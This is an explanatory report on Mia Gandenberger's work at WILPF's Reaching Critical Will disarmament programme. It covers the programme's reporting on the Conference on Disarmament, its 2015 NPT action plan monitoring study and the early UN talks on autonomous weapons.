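# Mia Gandenberger's career at Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom

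## What is Reaching Critical Will, and what do its staff do?

Mia Gandenberger worked in the mid-2010s for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The programme sends staff to UN arms talks to report what governments say and to press them to disarm, which is why her name appears in records of those talks.

WILPF is a feminist, anti-war organisation with offices in Geneva and New York and national branches, called sections, on several continents. Women opposed to the First World War founded it in The Hague on 28 April 1915, and disarmament was an early cause. When the League of Nations announced plans in 1925 for a World Disarmament Conference, women from 28 organisations in Britain and Ireland, including WILPF, organised a Peacemakers' Pilgrimage in support, according to an account from the London School of Economics.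 WILPF's annual report for 2015, *Celebrating 100 Years of peace activism*, lists disarmament as one of four programmes, alongside human rights, crisis response, and "women, peace and security", the UN's term for women's part in preventing and ending wars.

Felicity Ruby started Reaching Critical Will in 1999. She headed WILPF's UN office and later became the first staff member of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), according to The Things We Did Next's *Felicity Ruby*. In the Wilson Center's oral history *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), Acheson, the programme's present director, recalls that campaigners had attended UN nuclear meetings only occasionally before then, and that outsiders found it hard to learn what was happening in them or why it mattered. To address this, the new programme would help activists get into the meetings and write reports for everyone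 else, including diplomats who were new to the subject or whose governments could not staff every session.

In its first years the programme worked mainly on nuclear weapons. It has covered meetings of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 2000 and the General Assembly's First Committee since 2002, according to WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation*. The First Committee also deals with landmines and small arms, so covering it would probably have widened the programme's interests. The programme later worked on the arms trade, explosive weapons in towns and cities, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Madeleine Rees, WILPF's secretary general, summed up this range as "if it can kill you they have been on it" in *First Day without Beatrice Fihn at the Office* (2014), a farewell to a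 departing colleague.

A few forums account for most of this work. Stewart explains in *Dispatch from United Nations Headquarters* that all 193 UN member states can take part in the First Committee. The Conference on Disarmament has 65 members, according to UN Geneva. The table lists the newsletters the programme produces from each forum.

| Forum | What states do there | Newsletter |
| --- | --- | --- |
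| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Review a treaty, in force since 1970, against the spread of nuclear weapons | *NPT News in Review*, daily |
| UN General Assembly First Committee | Debate all kinds of weapons each October and adopt mostly non-binding resolutions | *First Committee Monitor*, weekly |
| Conference on Disarmament | Negotiate disarmament treaties, in principle | Reporting ended in March 2015 |
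| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately, under a 1980 treaty | *CCW Report*, daily |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Apply rules agreed in 2013 on transfers of conventional arms | *ATT Monitor*, daily |
| UN Programme of Action on small arms | Cooperate against the illicit trade in small arms and light weapons | *Small Arms Monitor*, daily |
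| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Carry out a ban adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021 | *Nuclear Ban Daily* |

### Covering a meeting

WILPF holds accreditation from the UN's Economic and Social Council, which gives non-governmental organisations formal standing at the UN, as Reaching Critical Will's *Who we are* notes. At some disarmament meetings, the programme's staff also act as the link between the UN and other campaign groups, and help those groups gain access. Campaigners who get in still have little speaking time. At the First Committee, they deliver their statements after the general debate. Gandenberger was one of the campaigners at a Geneva forum in March 2015 that the UN had set up specifically so that states and campaigners could talk. Government panellists opened every session with prepared texts and the campaigners shared the last minutes, according to WILPF's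 *Informal Civil Society Forum on the Conference on Disarmament* (2015).

Staff spend most of their time in the hall listening and taking notes. The 2015 NPT Review Conference, for example, ran for about four weeks, and WILPF followed all of it. That many notes are of little use until they are sorted by subject, and some of the programme's output consists of notes sorted this way. During the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2025, staff indexed speakers' references to what the programme calls Israel's genocide of Palestinians, along with other issues, and then wrote an analysis from the index.

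Staff also collect conference statements and post them with other conference documents while the meeting is still going on, according to Reaching Critical Will's *What we do*. WILPF says the collection for the 2015 Review Conference included statements and official letters that the public could find nowhere else.

Staff also write and edit publications. Reaching Critical Will says *NPT News in Review* contains analysis of the day's events, articles by campaign groups from around the world, interviews with diplomats, a calendar and cartoons. It comes out daily, so writers have only a few hours between the end of a session and the deadline. The *Monitor*, which covers the First Committee, is weekly, which gives the programme time to coordinate and edit while other organisations write much of the copy. In 2022 a group of students from Pace University in New York drafted weekly articles on the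 statements and resolutions of member states, according to an account one of them wrote for the university's International Disarmament Institute. A byline in the *Monitor* is therefore weak evidence on its own that WILPF employed the writer.

The documents stay online after the meeting. Acheson tells of outgoing diplomats who send their successors to the programme's website to find their own country's position from three years earlier, because their office no longer has a copy. The account is second-hand ("I've heard stories like that") and comes from the person who runs the archive, but it is believable because the explanation is ordinary. Acheson says the UN's own site is less complete and harder to search.

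### Lobbying alongside the reporting

The staff who take notes also lobby the delegations they write about. They draft statements for delivery in the hall and speak at side events, the panel discussions that governments and campaign groups hold around the official sessions. *December 2025 E-News* (Acheson, 2025) reports that in 2025 the programme covered thirteen meetings or series of meetings, drafted or co-drafted fourteen statements, made six written submissions to UN bodies, and published its newsletters and briefing books.

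The staff do much of their lobbying through coalitions. In 2015 WILPF sat on the steering groups of ICAN, the International Network on Explosive Weapons and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. A coalition partner may follow only one weapon, but Reaching Critical Will's staff move between forums and can tell partners what has worked elsewhere. Acheson regards this, together with the feminist analysis, as WILPF's particular contribution to ICAN.

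The Arms Trade Treaty is an example of this combination over several years. When the UN first took up the subject, Acheson recalls, most governments told campaigners that they did not see what arms sales had to do with gender-based violence. Reaching Critical Will and the women's network of the International Action Network on Small Arms kept raising the issue through about six years of preparatory meetings and two rounds of negotiation. By the end, more than 100 governments had signed statements calling for a legally binding provision on gender-based violence, and the treaty contains one. In August 2015, WILPF followed up with a briefing paper on the questions governments should ask about gender-based violence before approving an arms transfer.

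### Money and people

Reaching Critical Will is a small operation. In 2015 it accounted for 13% of spending at WILPF's Geneva secretariat and 19% at its New York office. By comparison, 40% of Geneva's spending went to crisis response, and 56% of New York's went to women, peace and security. That year was unusual because WILPF's centenary celebrations accounted for 20% of spending in Geneva and 11% in New York. Excluding them, disarmament's shares were roughly 16% and 21%.

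The annual report gives income of CHF 2.35 million for the Geneva office and US$453,330 for the New York office. If each office spent about what it took in, disarmament cost around CHF 306,000 in Geneva and US$86,000 in New York. These rough figures may count some money twice, because US$180,868 of New York's income came from Geneva. They suggest a budget on the scale of a few salaries, some travel and a website.

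Acheson said in early 2023 that the programme had three staff, out of about 30 people in WILPF as a whole, and had never had more than four. With so few people, nobody could specialise much. A photograph that WILPF published in June 2014 shows the disarmament team of Acheson, Beatrice Fihn, Gabriella Irsten and Gandenberger at a conference in Mexico, with a colleague from WILPF Nigeria. In December 2025, Acheson announced that the programme's manager, Emma Bjertén, would leave in March 2026 because of budget cuts at WILPF, and asked readers for donations.

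Acheson came to this work through internships. As an undergraduate, they worked for Randall Forsberg, a leader of the 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, mostly on the arms trade. After graduating, they joined Reaching Critical Will in New York as an intern in 2005, and by 2007 they were running the programme. Acheson recalls that WILPF trusted its interns to an unusual degree and gave them substantive work at the UN straight away. The arrangement turned out very well for Acheson, though, and other interns may remember it differently.

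For paid posts, Acheson looks for some experience of disarmament or the UN, and for people who can analyse government positions critically and from a feminist perspective and write quickly, sometimes daily. Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* describes other routes into the programme. Bjertén had been a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and a consultant on small arms. Laura Varella, a lawyer who had worked with non-governmental organisations in Brazil, began as a consultant to the programme, mainly on explosive weapons, and then joined the staff. Because people have joined this small team by at least three routes, Gandenberger's cannot be inferred from Acheson's.

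### Can a campaigner keep the record?

Reaching Critical Will wants particular outcomes from the meetings it covers, so its reporting may not be a reliable record. It may overstate support for its own side or pass quickly over good arguments on the other. Acheson told the Wilson Center's interviewer that the programme is "not an unbiased neutral party" and that all of its analysis is also advocacy. This advocacy is explicit in the newsletters. The editorials that Reaching Critical Will (2025) ran in the *First Committee Monitor* that October had titles such as "Time to Turn from Dominance to Disarmament".

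A second worry is that governments supplied about 41% of the Geneva secretariat's income in 2015, across all of WILPF's programmes. Acheson answers that Reaching Critical Will takes no money from nuclear-armed states, that its government donors mostly fund general work such as conference reporting and the archive, and that these donors have no say over content. Acheson adds that the programme sharply criticises some of its donors. A reader who knew which governments had donated could check that claim against the newsletters.

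The archive is the better reply to the charge of bias. The programme publishes the original statements beside its own account of them, so anyone who doubts a summary of, say, the French position can open the French text. Many openly neutral reporters offer less of a safeguard. It works well for questions of fact. A sceptic can check whether more than 100 governments signed statements on gender-based violence, but no collection of government statements will settle whether they did so "directly because of" Reaching Critical Will and its allies, as Acheson believes.

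The safeguard also depends on what the programme chooses to collect. Where its website holds the only public copy of a letter, readers have to trust the programme to have posted everything, including whatever was awkward for the campaign. The choice of which meetings to attend is also political. On 10 March 2015 WILPF announced that it was leaving the Conference on Disarmament after decades of coverage, saying that the body had done no substantive work for 17 years and had kept civil society at a distance. Those are defensible reasons for a campaign with three or four staff to spend its time elsewhere, but they are weaker reasons for a record-keeper to leave, since historians may want to know how the deadlock continued and will need another source for the months after that date.

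## What posts did Mia Gandenberger hold, and which meetings did she cover?

The earliest dated record of Gandenberger's work is a report from the Conference on Disarmament, which she signed for Reaching Critical Will in September 2013. The latest is a talk she gave in New York in June 2016. In between, she reported on the Conference, researched a long study of nuclear disarmament commitments, and delivered the speech with which WILPF left the Conference. The sources that name her give only one job title, "Associate", and do not record her education or when she joined and left.

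The title comes from a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots delegation list dated 1 May 2014, which also names Acheson as director, Beatrice Fihn as project manager and Gabriella Irsten as a second associate.

All four appear in the photograph from Mexico that WILPF published that June. The caption doesn't name or date the conference, but it was very probably the one on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons that Mexico hosted in Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014. This was the second of three such meetings. Norway hosted the first in Oslo in 2013, and Austria hosted the third in December 2014. Mexico also hosted an Arms Trade Treaty conference, but WILPF's *First Conference of State Parties of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2015) places it in Cancún in August 2015, after the photograph was published. The photograph is evidence that Gandenberger attended the conference it shows, but not of what she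 did there.

WILPF ran the picture to mark Fihn's departure to run ICAN, where she had long been WILPF's liaison. Monday 30 June 2014 was the office's first day without her. Madeleine Rees wrote that Fihn had been "the Geneva face and voice" of the disarmament work for four years, but did not name a successor.

Gandenberger may have taken over Fihn's work in Geneva, but no source gives her Fihn's title or says that she inherited the job. She was evidently doing much of the legwork there by March 2015, when she spoke for WILPF in the chamber and described collecting governments' statements at the door after each session. Her reports from the Conference after Fihn left do not in themselves show a change of duties, because she had already been signing such reports for almost ten months.

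### Reports from the gallery

At least eight of her signed reports on the Conference are online. Much of her reporting covered procedure, because the Conference has to agree on a programme of work before it can negotiate, and a single objection can block one.

Her first known report, *Approaching the end of the 2013 session, IWG looking for a way forward* (2013), covers the meeting of 3 September. Bangladesh spoke about negative security assurances on behalf of the Group of 21, a bloc of mostly non-aligned states. These assurances are promises by nuclear-armed states not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none, and the bloc wanted them in a binding treaty. Members then went into a closed session on their annual report. A week later, in *CD hears report of the Informal Working Group* (2013), Gandenberger covered the group seeking an acceptable programme of work. The Conference's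 secretary-general told members that they would all have to compromise to make progress.

Reaching Critical Will's index of its coverage, *CD Reports*, lists a report from 13 August 2013 headlined "CD fails again", three weeks before Gandenberger's first known byline. The index does not name authors, so she may have written some of the earlier reports too. Either way, the exasperation in her later reports was the programme's style at least as much as her own.

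*No time to lose* (2014) is a good example of how she worked. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon opened the 2014 session on 21 January by warning that events elsewhere might overtake the Conference. Gandenberger listed what each government said it wanted next. The United States, Canada and several European states gave priority to a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Russia's main concern was an arms race in space, and it saw no need to discuss the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Mexico announced the dates of the Nayarit conference. Gandenberger gave her own opinion at the end, under the heading "Notes from the gallery", writing that it was "painfully clear" that events had already overtaken the Conference. The text before that heading is a usable record of the meeting, even for readers who distrust campaigners.

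Two weeks later the members discussed whether to revive the working group. In *CD considers proposal on renewal of the IWG* (2014), she reported that the Conference's president, Eviatar Manor of Israel, had found no consensus on a programme of work.

The Conference's members then decided to exclude civil society, including Gandenberger, from a series of informal talks on nuclear disarmament, fissile material, security assurances and outer space, although Mexico asked them to reconsider. The talks were due to start within days. Gandenberger wrote in *CD to begin informal work without civil society* (2014) that Reaching Critical Will would not be able to report on them. This leaves a serious gap in her coverage, because the talks covered the Conference's main subjects. At the same public meeting, Michael Møller, the Conference's acting secretary-general, suggested a separate forum where members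 could meet campaigners. Delegations welcomed his suggestions and said they needed time to study them.

The war in Ukraine came up at the Conference on 24 June. *CD holds final public meeting before the break* (2014) covers an exchange between Ukraine, Russia and the United States over the Budapest Memorandum, the 1994 document that gave Ukraine security assurances when it renounced the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory.

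Her report on the end of that year's session, *Annual report of the CD adopted at final meeting* (2014), is the most critical. It begins with a dispute over a space weapons treaty drafted by Russia and China. The United States objected that the treaty had no means of verification and would let states possess, test and stockpile the weapons it was meant to keep out of orbit. China replied that negotiators could deal with verification later. Gandenberger criticised only the Conference's annual report, from which members had deleted a sentence welcoming more engagement with civil society. She wrote that after almost two decades without results, civil society had "certainly turned elsewhere".

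The 2015 session began no better. On 29 January, ten governments spoke in favour of a draft programme of work, but Pakistan objected to its mandate for negotiations on fissile material, and the draft failed. *CD fails to adopt a programme of work for its 2015 session* (2015) is her last known signed report from the Conference.

### The speech of 10 March 2015

Six weeks later WILPF gave up on the Conference. Gandenberger announced the decision in WILPF's annual statement for International Women's Day, and UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Discusses Negative Security Assurances* (2015) names her as the speaker. In earlier years the sitting president had read the statement out on WILPF's behalf. The statement was the only time in the year when the Conference let a campaign group speak in the chamber.

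Part of the text, which WILPF (2015) later published, describes what covering the Conference was like. The week before, security guards had sent her on a detour to the gallery because a dignitary was due to speak nearby about 20 minutes later. After ordinary sessions, she had to wait outside until an official brought her the statements. She said that members had agreed in 2004 to let civil society onto the floor before and after meetings, and that the practice had since changed without any recorded decision. WILPF did not face such treatment at the First Committee, or at meetings on the CCW and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

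Mexico's ambassador had recently proposed giving civil society more access. During the debate someone made a remark about "topless ladies throwing bottles of mayonnaise", which Gandenberger called sexist and degrading. She criticised more strongly the governments that had often praised WILPF's work, saying they had "put process over progress" when they asked for more time, raised further questions and let a very modest proposal fail.

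This debate determined when WILPF left, but Gandenberger said it was not the main reason. WILPF's main objection was that the Conference had stopped negotiating disarmament treaties and seemed more attached to the procedures that kept it deadlocked. WILPF offered to return if the Conference began to work again. Gandenberger was speaking for WILPF as well as herself, and Reaching Critical Will's *March 2015 E-News* (2015) repeats much of the speech's wording as the organisation's own. But she described the gallery and the door in the first person, so those details can reasonably count as her testimony.

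In reply to the speech, the British delegation said it was sad to hear the message and had opposed the Mexican draft "on process grounds alone". It wanted a proposed working group on working methods to consider the question as part of a package with other procedural proposals. This reply came close to demonstrating Gandenberger's complaint, although a government may sincerely think that a rule change belongs in a working group.

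WILPF was counting negotiations when it said the Conference had done no "substantive work" for 17 years, and by that measure it had a strong case. However, the outgoing president, from Mongolia, said the same day that members had held substantive discussions on all four core issues during his term, and 16 states spoke that morning, many at length about security assurances.

Gandenberger also called WILPF the only civil society organisation still paying attention to the Conference. The trade journalists Jacobson and Bradley (2015) agree with her in their headline, *Last Remaining Observer Group at Conference on Disarmament Abandons U.N. Forum*, but their opening sentence calls WILPF "one of the last remaining observers".

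Nine days later Møller went ahead with his forum, and Gandenberger was back among the Conference's members. She spoke on the last of five panels, about the future of the Conference and civil society's place in it. Irsten spoke on outer space. In its account of the day, WILPF argued that governments could either change the Conference or take disarmament elsewhere.

### A study of nuclear promises

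The day after the speech, Reaching Critical Will launched *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report*, the most substantial work with Gandenberger's name on it (*New publication*, 2015). The report (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) assessed what governments had done by February 2015 about each of the 64 actions in the plan that members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted in 2010. Its imprint lists Gandenberger alone as researcher, all three as writers and Acheson as editor, and includes thanks to Fihn for starting the project.

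The method was simple. The team looked through public sources, asked governments for information and gave each action a traffic light: green for states making progress, yellow for some effort and red for no concrete progress. Disarmament came out worst, with five green lights, six yellow and eleven red. Of the actions against the spread of nuclear weapons, 12 were green, nine yellow and three red. Actions on peaceful nuclear energy received 11 green lights, six yellow and one red. (The introduction gives the number of non-proliferation actions as 23, but the lights add up to 24, which is also the number needed to reach 64.)

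The colour ratings depend partly on judgement, because many of the actions only commit states to "encourage" or "facilitate" something, and the plan set no benchmarks for how much encouragement deserved a green light. The report acknowledges this, and also that few governments answered its questions. The Swiss foreign ministry paid for the work and its officials contributed input, though the views are the authors' own. Even with these limits, the gap between disarmament and the other two subjects does not look accidental. On disarmament, for instance, the five nuclear-armed members of the treaty had met several times since 2010 and concentrated on a glossary of nuclear terms, which the plan had not asked for.

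The political argument in the introduction should be credited to Acheson, who signed it. Nuclear-armed states and some of their allies wanted to extend the 2010 plan for at least another five-year cycle, and Acheson called this "extremely retrogressive". Acheson (2014) had made much the same case a year earlier in *Roll forward, not over*.

### Small arms, and the end of the trail

Gandenberger's last dated appearance was on 6 June 2016, when she spoke at a side event to a UN meeting on small arms at UN headquarters in New York (WILPF, 2016). The event launched a guide to keeping weapons out of the hands of people likely to use them for gender-based violence. Rebecca Gerome wrote the guide, *Preventing gender-based violence through arms control*, from interviews and documents on how governments license arms exports, and Acheson edited it (Gerome, 2016). According to PeaceWomen's *Event Summary*,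 Gandenberger presented its findings with Gerome and Marren Akatsa-Bukachi, who represented a women's network campaigning on small arms.

The table lists the work she did under her own name alongside other work by the programme. Its last column draws on the programme's index of Conference reports, Acheson's 2014 editorial, WILPF's *#UNGA71 First Committee on Disarmament* (2016) and *Reflections on the Second Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade* (2016), and Reaching Critical Will's *December 2016 E-News* (2016). She may have worked on any of these meetings, since a small team shared the work and a newsletter's front page usually names only its lead writer.

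| Forum | Author or speaker (autonomous weapons aside) | Listed delegate | Programme work that does not name her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Monitoring report, March 2015 | None found | Preparatory meeting, spring 2014 |
| Conference on Disarmament | Eight reports, September 2013 to January 2015; speech, 10 March 2015; forum panel, 19 March 2015 | None found | Reports before September 2013, indexed without authors |
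| UN First Committee | None found | None found | October 2016 session |
| Arms Trade Treaty | None found | None found | Talks from 2006 to 2013; second conference, August 2016 |
| Small arms | Side event, 6 June 2016 | None found | None found |
| CCW | None found | May 2014 meeting | Review conference, December 2016 |

The sources don't mention Gandenberger after June 2016. Allison Pytlak was the programme's manager by April 2018, when she spoke at an event covered in Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018). Pytlak's title is closer to Fihn's than to Gandenberger's, but the sources don't show whom she replaced. Reaching Critical Will's staff page, archived in January 2026, lists Acheson, Emma Bjertén and Laura Varella, so Gandenberger left sometime between the New York event in June 2016 and January 2026.

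## How did autonomous weapons become part of her work?

In November 2013 governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva, and Reaching Critical Will added those talks to the ones it covered. Gandenberger was on the campaign delegation to the first meeting, in May 2014, which is her only documented part in the talks. No known article on autonomous weapons carries her name, and there is no evidence that she wrote any of WILPF's statements on the subject.

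The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose main text sets general terms and whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons. Løvold notes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that there are five protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners wanted a sixth, on autonomous weapons. Speakers at the 2014 meeting often mentioned the laser protocol because it had banned a weapon in advance, in 1995.

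The CCW's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Gandenberger was already reporting on the effects of the same rule at the Conference on Disarmament.

### How the subject reached the CCW

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the first in-depth report on autonomous weapons by a non-profit organisation, in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants these weapons banned before anyone fields them, held its first press conference in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch (2014). WILPF co-founded the campaign, according to its own *Killer Robots Make Their Way to the Human Rights Council* (2014). Gandenberger's first known report for the programme came about five months after that press conference, so she may have taken on a subject that WILPF had already chosen.

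Governments first discussed the weapons together on 30 May 2013 at the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented a report on what he called lethal autonomous robots. He wanted a moratorium on them, according to the Arms Control Association. Twenty states responded. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, writes in *Report on Activities* (2014) that several, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked that the CCW take up the question.

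The choice of forum mattered because the CCW applies only to armed conflict, while human rights law also covers policing and other uses of force in peacetime. WILPF tried to keep autonomous weapons under discussion in both forums. In June 2014 it hosted a briefing for the Human Rights Council on the campaign's behalf, which Beatrice Fihn moderated.

In October 2013, sixteen states told the General Assembly's First Committee that they supported talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, signalled that he would propose a mandate at the CCW's annual meeting, which he was about to chair. On 15 November, the members adopted a mandate for four days of informal talks to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, after which the chair would write a report on his own responsibility. The mandate was modest, and a single objection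 could have blocked it, but in less than six months 44 states had spoken publicly about the weapons for the first time.

### The meeting of May 2014

The talks ran from 13 to 16 May and drew record attendance, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014). The UN counted 87 states. Wareham cites that figure but elsewhere gives 86 (74 parties and signatories and 12 observers). The campaign sent 40 people from 12 organisations. Its delegation list, drawn up before the meeting, names five people from WILPF who were due to attend, including Gandenberger.

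Campaigners had much better access than at the Conference on Disarmament, as Gandenberger pointed out in her 2015 speech. Nine non-governmental organisations made statements on the first day, and campaigners could question the invited experts and respond to governments during the sessions.

Simon-Michel divided the meeting into sessions on technical, ethical, legal and operational questions. The technical session included a debate between two roboticists. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain" and argued that well-designed machines could behave more ethically than soldiers and save civilian lives. He supported a moratorium but thought a ban was premature. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, a leading campaigner, replied that after decades of research nobody had a reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants.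 He also warned that nobody could predict how such weapons would behave against an enemy who adapted, or when they encountered each other.

All 18 invited experts were men. At the CCW's annual meeting that November, Croatia and the campaign asked for women to be included. Ten of the 30 presenters at the next experts' meeting were women.

Five states called for a ban during the week: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. No state said that it was developing fully autonomous weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of possible advantages.

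### Notes and bylines

Reaching Critical Will's team took notes throughout, and Wareham used them for the campaign's report that September. She also used her own notes, those of Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and two Harvard students, and the statements that the UN and Reaching Critical Will had posted online. She credits "the team" at Reaching Critical Will, "including Ray Acheson and Beatrice Fihn", but does not name Gandenberger. Gandenberger could well have taken some of the notes, since she did this kind of work at the Conference.

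The arrangement continued the next year. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015) again lists WILPF's notes among its sources but does not name a note-taker.

The programme also published five issues of its *CCW Report* on the May 2014 meeting. Fihn signed the editorial in the second, *A cautiously optimistic first day* (Fihn, 2014), and Acheson signed the one in the last. Fihn's editorial of 14 May described China and Russia as apparently the most hesitant about the decision to hold the meeting. The Chinese delegation seems to have read it, because that afternoon it objected that campaigners had called it "hesitant" and said it had "vigorously contributed" to the mandate.

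Gandenberger wrote none of the six lead articles the following year either. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Meeting of Experts 2015* (2015), Acheson wrote four alone and one with Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36, and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, wrote the other. The programme produced six more issues in 2016, but its index, *CCW Report* (Reaching Critical Will), gives only their titles.

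These bylines are weak evidence that Gandenberger wrote nothing on the subject, because each issue contained more than its lead article. The issue of 13 November 2017, for instance, opens with Wareham's *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems* (2017). It also contains a signed article about open letters from artificial intelligence researchers, an unsigned note on two Dutch reports and a notice of a side event. A junior member of staff could have written a good deal of the inside pages.

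One longer piece from the period, *Discussions on deadly weapons* (Reaching Critical Will), has no byline. It covers the CCW's annual meeting of November 2014, where members agreed to hold another round of talks the following April, though Russia doubted whether the talks should continue. The writer noticed that the chair had proposed five days of talks "with documentation", while the adopted text allowed "up to five days" and left out the documentation. Gandenberger paid the same attention to wording in her reports from the Conference, but so did the rest of the programme in its writing. With Fihn gone, Acheson and Gabriella Irsten are equally plausible authors.

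### The argument over human control

In *Fully Autonomous Weapons* (WILPF, 2014), released on the day the May meeting opened, WILPF called for a ban on weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". The law of war requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and combatants, and forbids civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military gain. Whether an attack meets these rules depends on the circumstances, and WILPF argued that no automatic mechanism could make that judgment. It believed better technology would not help, because law gets its meaning from free will. It also objected on moral grounds that letting machines kill people devalues human life. Existing law governs how armies use weapons, but WILPF said a treaty must also stop states from developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, or they would spread.

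The practical argument is the most robust of these, because weapons that work well may spread even faster than ones that don't. The other arguments are more vulnerable, since engineers might eventually resolve the doubts about whether the weapons can distinguish civilians, and philosophers disagree about free will.

Moyes explained the idea of meaningful human control at WILPF's briefing in June. He argued that a person who mindlessly presses a button when a machine supplies a target does not have it, and neither does someone sitting in a "dark room". His group wanted the law to require control over each individual attack. That requirement rules out the clearest cases but does not specify how much information and time a person needs for meaningful control. Moyes himself asked how much human judgement people could transfer to a machine before control stopped being meaningful.

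Canada replied to the campaigners that existing law was sufficient. Several governments also pointed to Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Moyes's group takes its name from this article. According to Fihn, Human Rights Watch replied that if existing law could deal with every problematic weapon, "there would be no need for the CCW to exist". Belarus similarly remarked that on this reasoning one could disband the Conference on Disarmament.

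These replies counter the claim that general rules are always enough, but they do not show that autonomous weapons need a rule of their own. That depends on what the weapons can do and how states would use them. Relying on reviews is a problem because each government examines its own weapons, so a lenient reviewer can approve a weapon that a strict one would reject. Australia raised this problem when it asked whether states might reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

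Three law professors on the meeting's first legal panel agreed that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal. One of them, Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva, accepted that computers could not yet distinguish civilians from combatants but thought they might one day. He also said that machines would not commit rape. Heather Roff, a campaigner with Sharkey's International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answered that rape in war is often state policy. Her point was that a machine without anger or lust would still follow the orders of whoever controlled it.

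Another panellist, Matthew Waxman of Columbia University, objected that requiring meaningful human control could cast doubt on many systems already in use. This is a serious problem for a ban. The Czech Republic, for example, said it could accept a ban on machines that search for and destroy targets with no human involved, but wanted to keep automatic defences against aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested making progress without first defining autonomy, by examining how people controlled existing weapons that select or attack targets by themselves in practice.

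The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a requirement in its defence department's 2012 policy, to "meaningful human control". American delegates said that weapons do not make decisions, because people set the criteria and machines compare what they detect with those criteria. They argued that "meaningful human control" did not cover everything people do when they develop, buy, deploy and use a weapon.

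The difference between the phrases matters in practice. Suppose engineers test a weapon thoroughly and a commander sends it into a defined area to attack anything that meets set criteria. The commander may have exercised appropriate judgement by the American standard, even though nobody looked at each target before the weapon fired. Under the rule Moyes's group wanted, the commander would need to show control over each attack. Israel favoured something close to the American approach, suggesting that people could limit a weapon's territory, targets and tasks, and program it to wait for instructions when a situation was unclear.

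Pakistan, which already supported a ban, also criticised the phrase because it worried that governments would adopt the language of human control as a weaker substitute. The campaign replied in 2015 that the two were equivalent, since a ban would forbid weapons without meaningful control and the alternative would require control over weapons. This is true if both are binding and use the same definition. Pakistan's concern was still reasonable, because a government could endorse the phrase in a speech without accepting any treaty.

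It is hard to tell from the campaign's accounts how much states agreed in May 2014. In *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, the last editorial of the week, Acheson called human control "the primary point of common ground". Wareham's report repeats the sentence almost word for word, so the two count as one judgement. Acheson also noted that India called the concept vague. Waxman, by contrast, told the Arms Control Association that many states recognised existing law as "a robust framework". Both descriptions may be accurate. Sweden, for instance, wanted people to make targeting decisions and also thought that existing law effectively ruled out autonomous weapons for the time being.

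Acheson was less fair in comparing the two sides' evidence. In the editorial, Acheson dismissed the case for the weapons as based on theories about future technology, but described the objections as based on "concrete" challenges known now. Most delegations regarded fully autonomous weapons as future technology, so the claim that they would never meet the law's standards was also a forecast.

### The talks since 2014

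The second meeting, in April 2015, was larger, with 90 countries and 50 campaigners. WILPF was one of six campaign co-founders to speak in the opening debate, but no source places Gandenberger there. Of the 32 states that spoke in that debate, 18 expressed interest in meaningful human control, while France called it "too vague". Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined the supporters of a ban. Only the United States and Israel said explicitly that they were keeping open the option of acquiring the weapons.

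WILPF (2016) announced that Reaching Critical Will would lobby at the third meeting, in April 2016, and report on it. The meeting took place two months before Gandenberger's last known appearance, but again nothing connects her with it. Later that year, the CCW's members agreed to set up a formal group of governmental experts, as the campaign had wanted. By the time the group first met in November 2017, 19 countries supported a ban, and Wareham suggested that campaigners might have to leave "this inconclusive talk shop" if it would not negotiate one. In the same newsletter, Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada recalled that when the CCW failed to act clearly on landmines and cluster munitions, a few countries took action at home and two treaties followed outside the CCW.

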